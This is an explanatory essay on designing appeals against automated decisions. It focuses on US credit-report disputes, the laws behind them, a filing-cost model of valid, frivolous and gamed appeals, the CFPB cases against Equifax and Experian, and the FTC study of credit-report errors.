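# Designing appeals against automated decisions that resist gaming and frivolous claims

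## How an appeal system sorts good claims from bad

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, approve a medical claim or remove a post. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected need a way to get them fixed. A *contestation channel* is any way for a person to challenge an automated decision or record and have it corrected. Each challenge filed through it is an *appeal*.

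Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan. The lender's software fetches her credit report, computes a score and declines her within seconds. The report lists an unpaid $1,900 hospital bill that belongs to another woman with almost the same name. A debt collector supplied the entry, and a *credit bureau*, a company that compiles credit reports, attached it to the wrong person. The three national bureaus in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders, debt collectors and other firms that supply the data in credit reports are called *furnishers*. The nurse writes to the bureau that the debt isn't hers. In credit reporting, an appeal like hers is usually called a *dispute*.

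A man who owes a hospital bill writes to a credit bureau that the debt isn't his, hoping that nobody will check. His letter is worded almost the same as one sent to the bureau that morning by someone who doesn't owe the debt in dispute.

The nurse's appeal is *valid* because the record is wrong. The man is *gaming* the channel because he deliberately uses it to overturn a correct decision or to profit from the delay. A *frivolous* appeal has no reasonable ground, but the person filing it may be sincere. For example, someone who has forgotten an old store card might dispute the debt without checking the statements they have at home. Many appeals are neither valid nor frivolous, since a person can have an arguable case and still be mistaken.

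The people who run the channel can make two kinds of error. Turning the nurse away would be a *wrongful rejection*, which would leave her with a more expensive loan or no car. Deleting the man's debt would be a *wrongful correction*, which would harm whoever lends to him next. A bureau could eliminate wrongful corrections by rejecting every dispute, or wrongful rejections by granting every one. Keeping both low with a limited staff is harder, and most of that work happens in *triage*, the sorting of appeals into those to reject, those to grant and those to pass on for fuller review.

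### Who has a right to contest

The nurse's right to dispute the data in her credit report comes from the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The bureau must investigate a dispute for free, usually within 30 days, but may drop one that it reasonably judges to be frivolous. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the lender's reasons for refusing her, but neither act requires the lender to reconsider its decision.

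Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or the law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the outcome. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats contestation as the core remedy in Article 22 and argues that it carries transparency duties with it, which makes sense because it's hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made.

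Article 22 remains unchanged for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. By March 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from the European digital rights network EDRi, the member states had dropped that part from their first compromise draft. Their May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right to contest. They announced a final negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has a position too, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

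The GDPR also has a provision against abuse. Requests are free, but a company may refuse or charge for a request if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under the May draft, repetition alone doesn't make a request excessive, but an offer to withdraw the request in return for some benefit suggests abuse.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened Britain's rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, hear her side, and let her obtain human intervention and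 contest the result. These safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so they don't cover a company that involves a competent person in it. A statutory regime for data protection complaints has also applied since 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

In the US, the newest rights come from the states, and two sets of rules start on 1 January 2027. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law, which a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a person signs off on the decision. After an adverse outcome, applicants can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for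 a human review, but the review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The right to correction does not cover scores or predictions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A loan applicant could therefore have a wrongly recorded hospital bill corrected, but could not demand a correction to the score itself.

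California's rules apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Those businesses must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and lists some exemptions, including one for certain hiring and admissions tools.

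It is unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act in the first months. The implementing rules were still in draft in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed an objection. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

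### Who files

These laws govern what a company does with an appeal once it arrives. Who sends one is a matter of incentives, and economists have a simple model for it. A person files when

q × B > c

where q is the chance of success, B is the gain from winning, and c is the *filing cost*, the money, time and effort that an appeal costs the person who files it. If the nurse has an 80% chance of saving $500 in interest, her appeal is worth $400 to her on average. She'll file unless filing costs her more than that.

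Economists apply the same rule to lawsuits. Richard Posner argued in 1972 that appeals help to correct legal errors, and *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell 1995) is the fullest early treatment. Steven Shavell asked why a society would pay for appeals when it could spend the money on making the first decision more accurate. His answer depends on what the losing party knows. The nurse knows that she never went to that hospital. Nobody at the bureau knows it, and checking every entry in every file would be very expensive. If people with real grievances appeal and the others mostly don't, reviewers get a small set of cases with a high share of errors, and they correct many mistakes cheaply. The losing party should also be the one to start the appeal, since the higher tribunal doesn't know which decisions to check.

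An invented example shows how much that "if" matters. Suppose software issues 100,000 denials, 10,000 of them wrong, and winning an appeal is worth $500 to anyone. A wrongly denied person who appeals has a 0.8 chance of winning (q), because reviewers usually spot a real error. For a correctly denied person, q is 0.05, because reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose filing an appeal costs $50. People who were wrongly denied expect $400 from an appeal, so they file. People who were rightly denied expect $25, so they don't file. Reviewers receive 10,000 appeals, all of them valid, and correct 8,000 errors. Any filing cost between $25 and $400 would have produced the same split.

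If the filing cost falls to $2, perhaps because software fills in the form, even a bad appeal, with an expected value of $25, is worth filing. All 100,000 people then file, and only one appeal in ten is valid. If the staff can review 10,000 appeals and pick them at random, they reach about 1,000 valid ones and correct about 800 errors. They also mistakenly grant about 450 of the other 9,000. The backlog doesn't deter people who were rightly denied, because with a one-in-ten chance of review, a bad appeal still has an expected value of $2.50, which is more than the filing cost.

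Finally, suppose that better evidence or better-trained reviewers cut the success rate of bad appeals from 5% to 0.3%. A bad appeal is then worth $1.50 on average, so people who were rightly denied stop filing, and the staff again have time for everyone who was wrongly denied.

| Filing cost | Chance that a bad appeal succeeds | Appeals | Valid appeals that get a review | Errors corrected | Wrongful corrections |
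|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| $2 | 5% | 100,000 | about 1,000 | about 800 | about 450 |
| $2 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The two good outcomes in the table differ in cost. With a $50 filing cost, people who were wrongly denied spend a total of $500,000 to fix errors that weren't their fault, while those who were rightly denied spend nothing because they never file. Accurate review sorts claims the same way and costs filers $20,000, though the better reviewing also costs money.

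Reviewers have to be very accurate, though, and more so as filing gets cheaper. People who were rightly denied stay away only while their chance of winning, q, is below c divided by B, which is 0.4% at a cost of $2. If an AI agent could file for ten cents, reviewers would have to grant no more than two bad appeals in 10,000 to keep them away. Review also has to become more accurate, not just stricter. Reviewers could make bad appeals succeed less often by demanding three more documents from everybody, but some of the people who were wrongly denied wouldn't have the documents, and their q would fall too.

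The *reversal rate*, the share of decided appeals that end in the appellant's favour, depends at least as much on who files as on how good the original decisions were. The software wrongs 10,000 people in every row of the example, but the reversal rate is 80% when only those people file and 12.5% when everybody does. A high rate is therefore not proof that the original decisions were bad, though people often read it that way. Finding out how often triage goes wrong requires a *random audit*, a full review of a random sample of appeals already decided.

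### What else the economics adds

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal can lead the first decision-maker to make better decisions, even when nobody appeals. Insofar as decision-makers anticipate appeals and prevent them by deciding well, this benefit adds almost nothing to the cost of running the system. For a lender, this only works if reversals hurt it. Otherwise it has little reason to fix its software, and may even take less care, expecting the appeals desk to catch its mistakes.

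*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) describes something close to triage. In its model, an appeal isn't worth hearing if its chance of success is below some threshold. In a middle range, the court should take a preliminary look and decide whether to hear the case, and stronger cases should go straight to a full hearing. That's a sensible way to use a reviewer's time, but reviewers don't know an appeal's chance of success when it arrives. Strong and weak appeals can look alike, and estimating their chances already requires some of the review.

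*A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* contains a more basic objection. In it, Edward Schwartz questioned Shavell's "assumption/result that only legitimate appeals are brought". Part of the dispute was over what a judge may infer from the fact that somebody appealed. In the first row of the table, every appeal is valid, so a reviewer who knows that could save a great deal of work by granting them all unread. Once people found out, a bad appeal would be almost certain to succeed, and 90,000 more people would file. Shavell avoids the problem by assuming that the appeals judge looks only at what happened at trial and infers nothing from the appeal itself. That is a fair description of a judge's job. In a company's back office, where managers count the minutes that staff spend on each case, somebody has to maintain that discipline, and the temptation to grant appeals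 unread is strongest when the appeal channel works well.

### Where the model breaks down

The model gives everyone the same filing cost, but in practice the cost is often highest for the people the error hurt most. A man who lost his flat over a false record may have no fixed address for the reply. A woman whose ex-husband took out loans in her name may need a police report against him. Someone on an hourly wage loses pay for each hour on hold. Suppose that half of the 10,000 wronged people in the example face a real cost of $450. Their appeals are worth $400, so they don't file, and the number of corrected errors drops from 8,000 to 4,000 with no change in the fee or the quality of review. The man with the genuine debt, who copied his letter from a website, is unaffected. A filing cost deters the people who find filing hardest, so it separates good claims from bad only if everyone's costs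 are similar. A later section on design tools covers the evidence on how much real fees and hurdles deter each group.

The model also assumes that people know their own q, and many don't. If an appeal costs $50 and winning gains $500, a person files only if she thinks her chance is above 10%. A wronged applicant who assumes the computer must be right, or that nobody reads these letters, will put her chance below that and give up a claim she would probably have won. If the refusal came without reasons, she may not even know there was an error. Shavell's argument depends on what the losing party knows, so the notices and access rights in the Colorado and California rules matter for sorting claims as well as for fairness.

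People can also overestimate their chances. An *intermediary* is a firm or agent that files appeals for others, usually for a fee, and one that charges per appeal has an incentive to overstate a client's chances. Suppose one in ten of the rightly denied comes to believe they have a 30% chance of winning. An appeal then seems worth $150 to those 9,000 people, so they file even if it costs $50. The caseload rises to 19,000, and a staff that can review 10,000 appeals reaches only about 5,300 of the valid ones. The extra filers may all be honest people who think they'll probably lose but believe their chance is six times better than it is.

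Some channels grant *provisional relief*, a benefit that lasts while the appeal is being checked. The delay alone can then make a hopeless appeal worth filing, as it does in parts of the credit-repair business.

Some bad appeals come from honest people. The store-card holder described at the start believes every word of her letter. A rule that punishes people for losing would treat her like the man who lied, and it would also punish the 2,000 wronged people in the first row of the table whose valid appeals fail because a reviewer missed the error. People with bad motives can also make valid claims. A man who disputes every line of his credit report in the hope that something will be removed may well be right about one of them, and the bureau still ought to fix that line.

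## How US credit bureaus process disputes

A consumer can dispute an entry on her credit report by post, by phone or on the bureau's website. Section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code) sets the deadlines. The bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher, the company that supplied the entry, such as a debt collector, and must pass on all the relevant information the consumer sent. It usually has 30 days to complete a "reasonable reinvestigation", or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. If the entry is inaccurate or incomplete, or the bureau can't verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. The bureau must send her the result in writing within five business days of finishing the reinvestigation.

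Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must delete a disputed entry that it can't verify. Someone wrongly listed as owing a hospital bill therefore doesn't have to prove that she was never a patient. The same rule helps a patient who does owe the bill if the debt collector has lost the paperwork. A bureau that deletes an entry within three business days doesn't have to ask the furnisher (the company that reported the debt) about it, so granting a dispute is cheaper than investigating it. Bureaus don't grant every dispute because lenders pay them for reports and want real debts included.

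### What the code leaves out

The bureau passes the nurse's dispute to the collector through e-OSCAR, a web platform that Equifax and three other bureaus own jointly. Much of what outsiders know about this step comes from two cases that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for credit reporting, brought in January 2025. *Consent Order* (2025) gives the agency's findings against Equifax, which settled without admitting or denying them. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) opened a lawsuit against Experian, which denies the allegations.

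The collector receives a one-page electronic form called an Automated Credit Dispute Verification. It shows the nurse's name, address, birth date and Social Security number, the debt as her report currently lists it, and a three-digit code for the reason she disputes it. The form sometimes includes a short free-text description, and the bureau can attach her documents. The bureau and the collector usually have no other contact about the dispute.

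Suppose a woman disputes a hospital debt. She writes that she has never been to that hospital and that the patient has a different middle initial, and she encloses a letter from the billing office confirming this. The form sent to the collector might reduce all of it to a code for "not my account", the same code that a man lying about his debt would get. If her letter and its enclosure don't reach the collector, it has little basis for telling the two disputes apart.

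According to the CFPB, bureaus also chose codes that didn't fit the dispute. Suppose a borrower owed $5,000, settled with the lender for $3,000 and paid it, but the lender still reports $2,000 outstanding. The closest option on Experian's website was "Account paid in full", which Experian translated into a code meaning that the borrower disputes the account's status. The lender would then look up the account, see an unpaid balance and confirm the status. e-OSCAR has a code for claims that a debt was settled, but Experian allegedly never used it for online disputes.

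Equifax's website offered consumers a short menu of reasons that matched fewer than a quarter of the codes in its own system. People who wrote or phoned could fare just as badly. Equifax's procedures steered its agents towards a few common, generic codes. Experian's agents allegedly used the code "Claims inaccurate information. Did not provide specific dispute" for people who had been specific, which made careful disputes look careless.

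Equifax generally accepted a document as proof only if it showed the consumer's name, address and full account number and, for some sources, the furnisher's letterhead. A billing-office letter with a partial account number would fail. The company didn't publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their documents. Contrary to its own policy, its agents never looked at most of the documents people uploaded online.

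Codes do let software route and count millions of disputes, and section 611 requires the national bureaus to run an automated system through which a furnisher can report a correction to all of them at once. That system helps the nurse if the collector admits the mistake, but her evidence is less likely than the code to reach the collector.

### The furnisher's answer

The furnisher, the company that reported the debt, replies with a two-digit code telling the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry. In December 2023, e-OSCAR's operators added two reply codes that furnishers had asked for, according to the platform's update page. One means that the information was accurate when the furnisher last submitted it. Furnishers have no field for explaining what they checked. The CFPB found that Equifax adopted the furnisher's reply without any review in the vast majority of disputes.

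In the nurse's case, the collector may answer honestly. A woman with almost the same name does owe $1,900, and the collector's database confirms it. A careful clerk would notice that the birth date doesn't match, but a hurried one, or a program that compares only names and balances, would reply that the entry is accurate. The bureau made the mistake, but it has asked the collector to check the entry. Such mix-ups are easy to make. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, a briefing from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes that the bureaus accept a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number.

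The furnisher, the company that supplied the disputed information, is a party to the dispute. If it is a debt collector, it is checking its own work, and it has an interest in keeping the debt on the report because that puts pressure on the debtor to pay. An independent reviewer would weigh the consumer's evidence against the collector's. A bureau that adopts the collector's reply sees its conclusion without its evidence, and may not have looked at the consumer's evidence either. Furnishers do concede some disputes, and bureaus accept those replies too, so the National Consumer Law Center is a little unfair in comparing the bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant". But a bureau that accepts every reply automatically can resolve disputes only as accurately as the furnisher does.

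The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted obviously inconsistent replies from furnishers, such as an overdue amount larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the borrower had paid off the loan. Experian's software sometimes altered such data until it looked consistent, without asking the furnisher which figure was right. Neither company routinely checked bankruptcy court records, which are cheap and would have settled many disputes.

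Delay presumably led Experian to make the opposite error too, deleting some accurate entries. According to the complaint, between February 2019 and February 2020 it deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries because it hadn't finished investigating within 30 days, then processed the disputes late and put some of the entries back. A correctly deleted debt can also reappear. If the collector sells the hospital debt after the nurse wins, the new owner can report it again under its own name, and both bureaus' matching rules often failed to recognise it as the same debt.

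### When a bureau calls a dispute frivolous

Section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a bureau stop investigating if it "reasonably determines that the dispute by the consumer is frivolous or irrelevant". The act defines neither word, and its one example is a consumer who hasn't provided enough information to investigate. Within five business days of its decision, the bureau must send the consumer a notice that gives its reasons and identifies the information it needs, though it can use a standard form to identify the information. A consumer who forgot to name the account can then supply the name and try again.

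Until Congress rewrote the section in 1996, the act also stated that contradictory information in a consumer's file was not in itself a reason to think her dispute frivolous. A bureau couldn't reject a dispute simply because its records disagreed with the consumer, as they do in almost every dispute. The rewrite dropped that sentence and added the notice, so protection against such rejections now depends on the word "reasonably".

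Repeat disputes are the hardest to judge, because someone who sends the same letter every month may be trying to wear the bureau down, or may be right and still waiting for a proper answer. According to a bank regulator's help page, *What is a frivolous or irrelevant dispute?*, a repeat dispute sent directly to a furnisher is frivolous only if the furnisher has already met its legal duties on the earlier one. Equifax's policy for disputes it received, however, was to presume that after two disputes about the same item within 90 days, any more were frivolous unless they contained new information.

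The CFPB objected that Equifax couldn't reliably tell whether its earlier investigations had failed, or whether a corrected error had come back. It described consumers as "trapped in a cycle of repeatedly filing Disputes". The document rules made this worse. If nobody opened the nurse's letter from the billing office the first two times, enclosing it a third time gives Equifax nothing new. The order doesn't forbid Equifax from presuming that a repeat dispute is frivolous, but Equifax must now read the record of the earlier disputes first.

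Some federal judges also excuse a bureau from resolving a dispute that is "legal", or that concerns an error which isn't "objective and verifiable". The NCLC, which campaigns against this doctrine, cites a Florida identity-theft case in which the thief pleaded guilty and the court still cleared the bureau and the card lender. The judges have a point, since a clerk can't rule on whether a contract is valid. The NCLC replies that the act requires bureaus to delete what they can't verify, which seems right where an entry rests on a legal question nobody has settled.

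Many disputes never reach the frivolous test, because bureaus throw out letters that they think came from unauthorised third parties. A House subcommittee obtained data from all three bureaus, and its chairman's letter to the CFPB (Clyburn, 2022) reports at least 13.8 million such submissions between 2019 and 2021. Experian kept no tally, so the true number is higher. Equifax looked for letters with identical language and format from the same zip code. Experian compared ink colours and fonts, and TransUnion compared the size, colour and type of envelopes. These filters are meant to catch credit-repair firms, which a later section describes.

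The nurse's letter and the lying man's had almost the same wording, so such a filter could discard both. The CFPB publishes template letters for consumers, and the bureaus have dismissed legitimate complaints that used them. Equifax doesn't reply to mail that it attributes to third parties, so the sender doesn't even get the reasons a bureau gives when it finds a dispute frivolous. Clyburn suggested that the CFPB audit a random sample of the discarded submissions, which would be the most direct way to find out how many were valid.

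Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, ran into several of these problems. ProPublica (2026) reported that her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan had cut her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she wasn't responsible for the debt. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion wouldn't discuss her case, but told ProPublica that it can't change information without "sufficient documentation and clear instruction from the consumer".

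### How much time a dispute gets

In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million line items. If they had handled every item by hand, each would have had about 222,000, or one every 32 seconds over a 2,000-hour working year. The time available per item would have been even shorter in practice, because the 171 included anyone who spent any time on disputes or on complaints from the CFPB. TransUnion's workforce was 8,200 worldwide, according to *Testimony of John Danaher* (Danaher, 2021), prepared for a House hearing at which he represented the company.

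The table compares TransUnion with its competitors, using the 2021 data in Clyburn. Time per item is reported staff hours divided by the number of items, except for TransUnion, which couldn't report its hours.

| Bureau | Items disputed | Staff involved | Staff hours on disputes | Staff time per item | Submissions sent to furnishers | Disputed items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 36.2 million | 1,040 | 699,000 (estimate) | about 70 seconds | 62% | 5% |
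| Experian | 37.4 million | 730 | 222,000 | about 21 seconds | 54% | 5% |
| TransUnion | 37.9 million | 171 | unknown | 32 seconds at most | 80% | 24% |

Experian had four times TransUnion's staff but spent only about 21 seconds per item. It also reported that the average dispute took seven minutes of staff time. Both figures can be correct only if staff worked on about 1.9 million disputes that year. According to the CFPB's complaint, Experian usually handled over a million disputes a month, so most probably never reached a person.

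TransUnion deleted almost five times as large a share of items as the other two bureaus, although all three handled a similar number. The data don't show whether TransUnion corrected more errors or wrongly deleted more debts that were accurate.

Staffing had been falling at two of the three bureaus. TransUnion went from 255 people in 2019 to 171, and Equifax went from 1,300 to 1,040, a drop it attributed to automation. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) warned that automation can save companies work by shifting it to consumers, and that consumers would increasingly use technology of their own. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since hired more people, but wouldn't say how many. ProPublica later reported that senators have asked all three bureaus for data on their disputes and staffing.

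The bureaus defend their handling of disputes by arguing that most are simple, that speed serves consumers, and that many disputes are abusive. Each argument has some merit. Many disputes need no judgement: Experian told the subcommittee that an "update" may simply add a recent payment rather than correct a mistake. In such cases the furnisher has the answer, and a computer query is the quickest way to get it. A borrower with an open mortgage application would rather have that answer in three days than in thirty.

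Reading every submission would also be expensive. Submissions to Equifax covered about 2.6 items each. If TransUnion's ratio was the same, it received about 14.7 million submissions in 2021. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,200 full-time staff, seven times as many people as it had.

The claim about abuse is harder to weigh. The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit-repair organisations file a large number of them. Experian's *CFPB Factsheet* (2021) likewise says that very active filers account for a growing share of complaints to the regulator. Abuse on that scale is plausible and is a good reason to sort disputes quickly, but it doesn't justify sorting them by envelope colour or ignoring a bank letter in a dispute that has passed the filter. The share of disputes that are valid also matters, and the next section covers error rates.

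### The Equifax order and the Experian suit

Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty in January 2025. The CFPB's findings go back to October 2017, and Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. If that volume was steady, the penalty comes to about 23 cents per dispute, which would pay for less than a minute of a clerk's time at $15 an hour. A penalty that small gives a bureau little reason to investigate more carefully, so the required reforms matter more than the penalty.

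Under the CFPB's order, Equifax's website must offer consumers every dispute code, show examples of the documents it accepts and let people track their disputes. Results letters must show the entry before and after the investigation, since some of Equifax's letters had stated that it both verified and deleted the same item. Equifax must also write rules that catch illogical replies from furnishers, and must follow up on those replies. Before rejecting a repeat dispute, it must look into why the earlier ones didn't settle the matter. It must review a sample of repeat disputes every month and a general sample of disputes every quarter, much like the random audits described earlier.

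The order focuses human review on disputes with conflicting information and doesn't require a person to read every dispute. This partly answers the bureaus' point about volume.

Equifax must also score its furnishers on how often they send illogical replies, how many repeat disputes they receive and how often they confirm disputed data, and must identify those whose data it should remove. The confirmation rate is ambiguous in the same way as a reversal rate. A furnisher that confirms 95% of disputed entries may not be reviewing the disputes, or it may have accurate records and receive many unfounded disputes. Equifax would have to investigate some of those disputes itself to tell the difference.

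The order gave Equifax until about May 2026 to open the new website. The CFPB's docket for *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* listed no filing to end the order when last checked in June 2026. ProPublica found that Equifax, unlike the other two bureaus, did not sharply cut the share of CFPB complaints it resolved in consumers' favour after the regulator retreated in 2025. This is consistent with the order having had some effect, but the order doesn't mention complaints, and one company is weak evidence.

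The CFPB's case against Experian has also continued since the change of administration. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the CFPB dropped six credit-reporting cases but kept this one. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some claims as too old but held that the CFPB had sufficiently alleged faulty intake and incomplete records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). After two rounds of argument over time limits, the judge refused in October 2025 to dismiss the CFPB's second amended complaint. As of July 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* No court has yet decided whether Experian's investigations were reasonable. Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

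ProPublica found that the CFPB approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and that settlement talks ended shortly after the change of administration. TransUnion, which reported the fewest dispute staff of the bureaus, is therefore not under an order like Equifax's.

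## How often disputed credit reports turn out to be wrong

The bureaus' claim that many disputes are abusive is hard to judge without knowing how often disputed entries are wrong. The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which Congress ordered in 2003 to measure the accuracy of credit reports. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) gives the main results and reviews earlier estimates, which varied widely. A 1992 study for the bureaus' trade association implied that errors had cost 0.24% of refused applicants their credit. A consumer group's 2004 survey found mistakes in 79% of reports. The 1992 study counted only people who requested their report and then got the refusal reversed, while the survey counted any mistake people spotted in their own reports, however trivial.

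### How the FTC ran its study

The three bureaus supplied a random sample of about 200,000 people with credit files, and the FTC invited 28,549 of them by post. Of those whose letters arrived, 3.9% (1,003 people) took part. The agency excluded two participants for unreliable answers. Pilot studies had shown that people with poor credit reply least and have the most errors, so the agency sent them more letters and offered them $75 instead of $25. The final sample closely matched the national distribution of credit scores.

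The sample may be biased because 96% of the people invited declined to join. People who suspect a mistake have more reason to sign up, and participants had more than twice as many accounts already under dispute as people who ignored the letter, which would inflate the error rate. On the other hand, participants were younger and better educated than the general population, and such people tended to have fewer errors, which would lower it. The FTC found that the files of participants and of people who ignored the letter were alike in most other respects, and it expected only modest bias.

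Each participant received all three credit reports by post and went through them on the phone with a trained researcher, who could clear up some apparent errors, such as an account listed under an unfamiliar company name. An alleged error counted as "potentially material" if it concerned information used to calculate a credit score, such as a late payment, a debt in collection or an account belonging to someone else, so a misspelt street name didn't count.

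The researcher then wrote a dispute letter to each bureau concerned, stating what was wrong and how the entry should read. The participant only had to sign it, add a birth date and Social Security number, and post it in the stamped envelope. Because the original sample was so large, a bureau was unlikely to recognise a letter as coming from a participant.

At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled new reports and looked for changes. Scores move for many reasons in eight weeks, so FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, took a frozen copy of the original report, applied only the changes the bureau had made in response to the dispute, and recalculated the score.

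### What happened to the disputes

The table gives the results per person and per report. A risk tier is a band of scores that lenders treat alike. The FTC used FICO's bands for car loans. In May 2012, a five-year car loan cost about 3.7% a year in the top band and 17.3% in the bottom one.

| Stage | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26.2%) | 572 (19.3%) |
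| Bureau changed at least one disputed item | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose into a better risk tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

Of the people who alleged an error, 79% got some change. That figure is generous to the bureaus, since it counts a person who won one dispute out of six. Only 97 people had all their disputes settled, while 109 had some settled and 56 got no changes. A few of the 56 may never have posted their letters, as the researchers couldn't confirm it for 23 people. Counted by item, the bureaus changed 864 of 1,561, or 55%. Participants made the nurse's complaint, that a debt in collection belonged to someone else, about 413 items, and the bureaus changed 209 of them, or about half.

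These people had little reason to game the dispute process. They would have liked higher scores, but they got paid whether or not they found an error, and the researchers warned them that a dispute could lower their score, as it did for nine people. They also had expert help and almost no filing cost. Ordinary disputes seem to succeed much less often. Participants who asked for an item to be removed succeeded 52% of the time, whereas the bureaus deleted between 5% and 24% of disputed items in 2021. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 figures come a decade later and include people who wanted a correction rather than a deletion, but the gap is wide. Probably the ordinary caseload contains far more bad disputes, as the bureaus say, and good disputes also fail more often when nobody helps to write them. Deletion rates alone can't show how much each contributes.

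Errors were concentrated among people who already had poor credit. Of the reports on which a bureau changed some disputed items but not others, two-thirds had scores below 620. Many of these people presumably had real unpaid debts as well as wrongly recorded ones, so a filter that judges the person rather than each disputed entry would get some entries wrong. Corrections changed the scores of 22% of Black participants and 11% of white participants. The FTC suggests that this is because non-white participants had more debts in collection, and so more entries that could be wrong. They averaged 2.6 such debts, compared with 0.7 for white participants.

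### Why a changed entry doesn't prove an error

The FTC called an error "confirmed" when a bureau changed the entry, but acknowledged that it could observe only the change. Nobody in the study checked the original loan agreements or hospital records, so the study lacks *ground truth*, or independent knowledge of whether each entry was right.

A bureau must delete what it can't verify, so an accurate debt disappears if the furnisher doesn't reply in time. Some furnishers also change any item a consumer disputes, regardless of their own records, according to Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*. The FTC also defined a confirmed error broadly. If a participant asked for a $200 card balance to read zero and the bureau deleted the whole card instead, the FTC counted a confirmed error, though the balance may have been correct.

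An unchanged entry proves just as little, since a furnisher whose records are wrong will still find that the entry matches them.

Disagreement between bureaus gives a rough idea of how often the process failed, even when the correct answer is unknown. Participants disputed 376 items with more than one bureau, and the bureaus took different action on about 99 of them (26%). Because an account either belongs to a person or doesn't, at least one bureau got it wrong each time, unless the bureaus held different versions of the entry or one corrected what another deleted. The real number of mistakes could be higher, because bureaus can also agree on a wrong answer, most obviously when the same furnisher sends them all the same mistaken confirmation.

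FICO also calculated how scores would have changed if every participant had been right about everything. Scores would have risen on 11.6% of reports instead of 6.6%, and by 25 points or more on 150 reports instead of 62. The disputes that failed were therefore disproportionately about the entries that lowered scores the most. Lenders and collectors may defend those entries harder, or people may be more inclined to deny a debt that does them a lot of damage. I expect some of each, but the data fit either explanation.

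Even the 11.6% figure may understate the error rate. It leaves out mistakes that participants missed, and it gives almost no information about mistakes in their favour, since people mostly disputed negative entries. A lender would care about both kinds.

### What people thought a year later

In late 2012 the same researchers went back to the people with at least one disputed item that no bureau had changed, and reached 121 of 179. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), 37 of the 121 now accepted the original entries as correct, and 84 still believed that at least one was wrong. These answers don't prove who was right. But people rarely have a motive to accept a debt that isn't theirs, so the 37 were probably mistaken when they first disputed the entries, even though they had already gone through their reports line by line with an expert.

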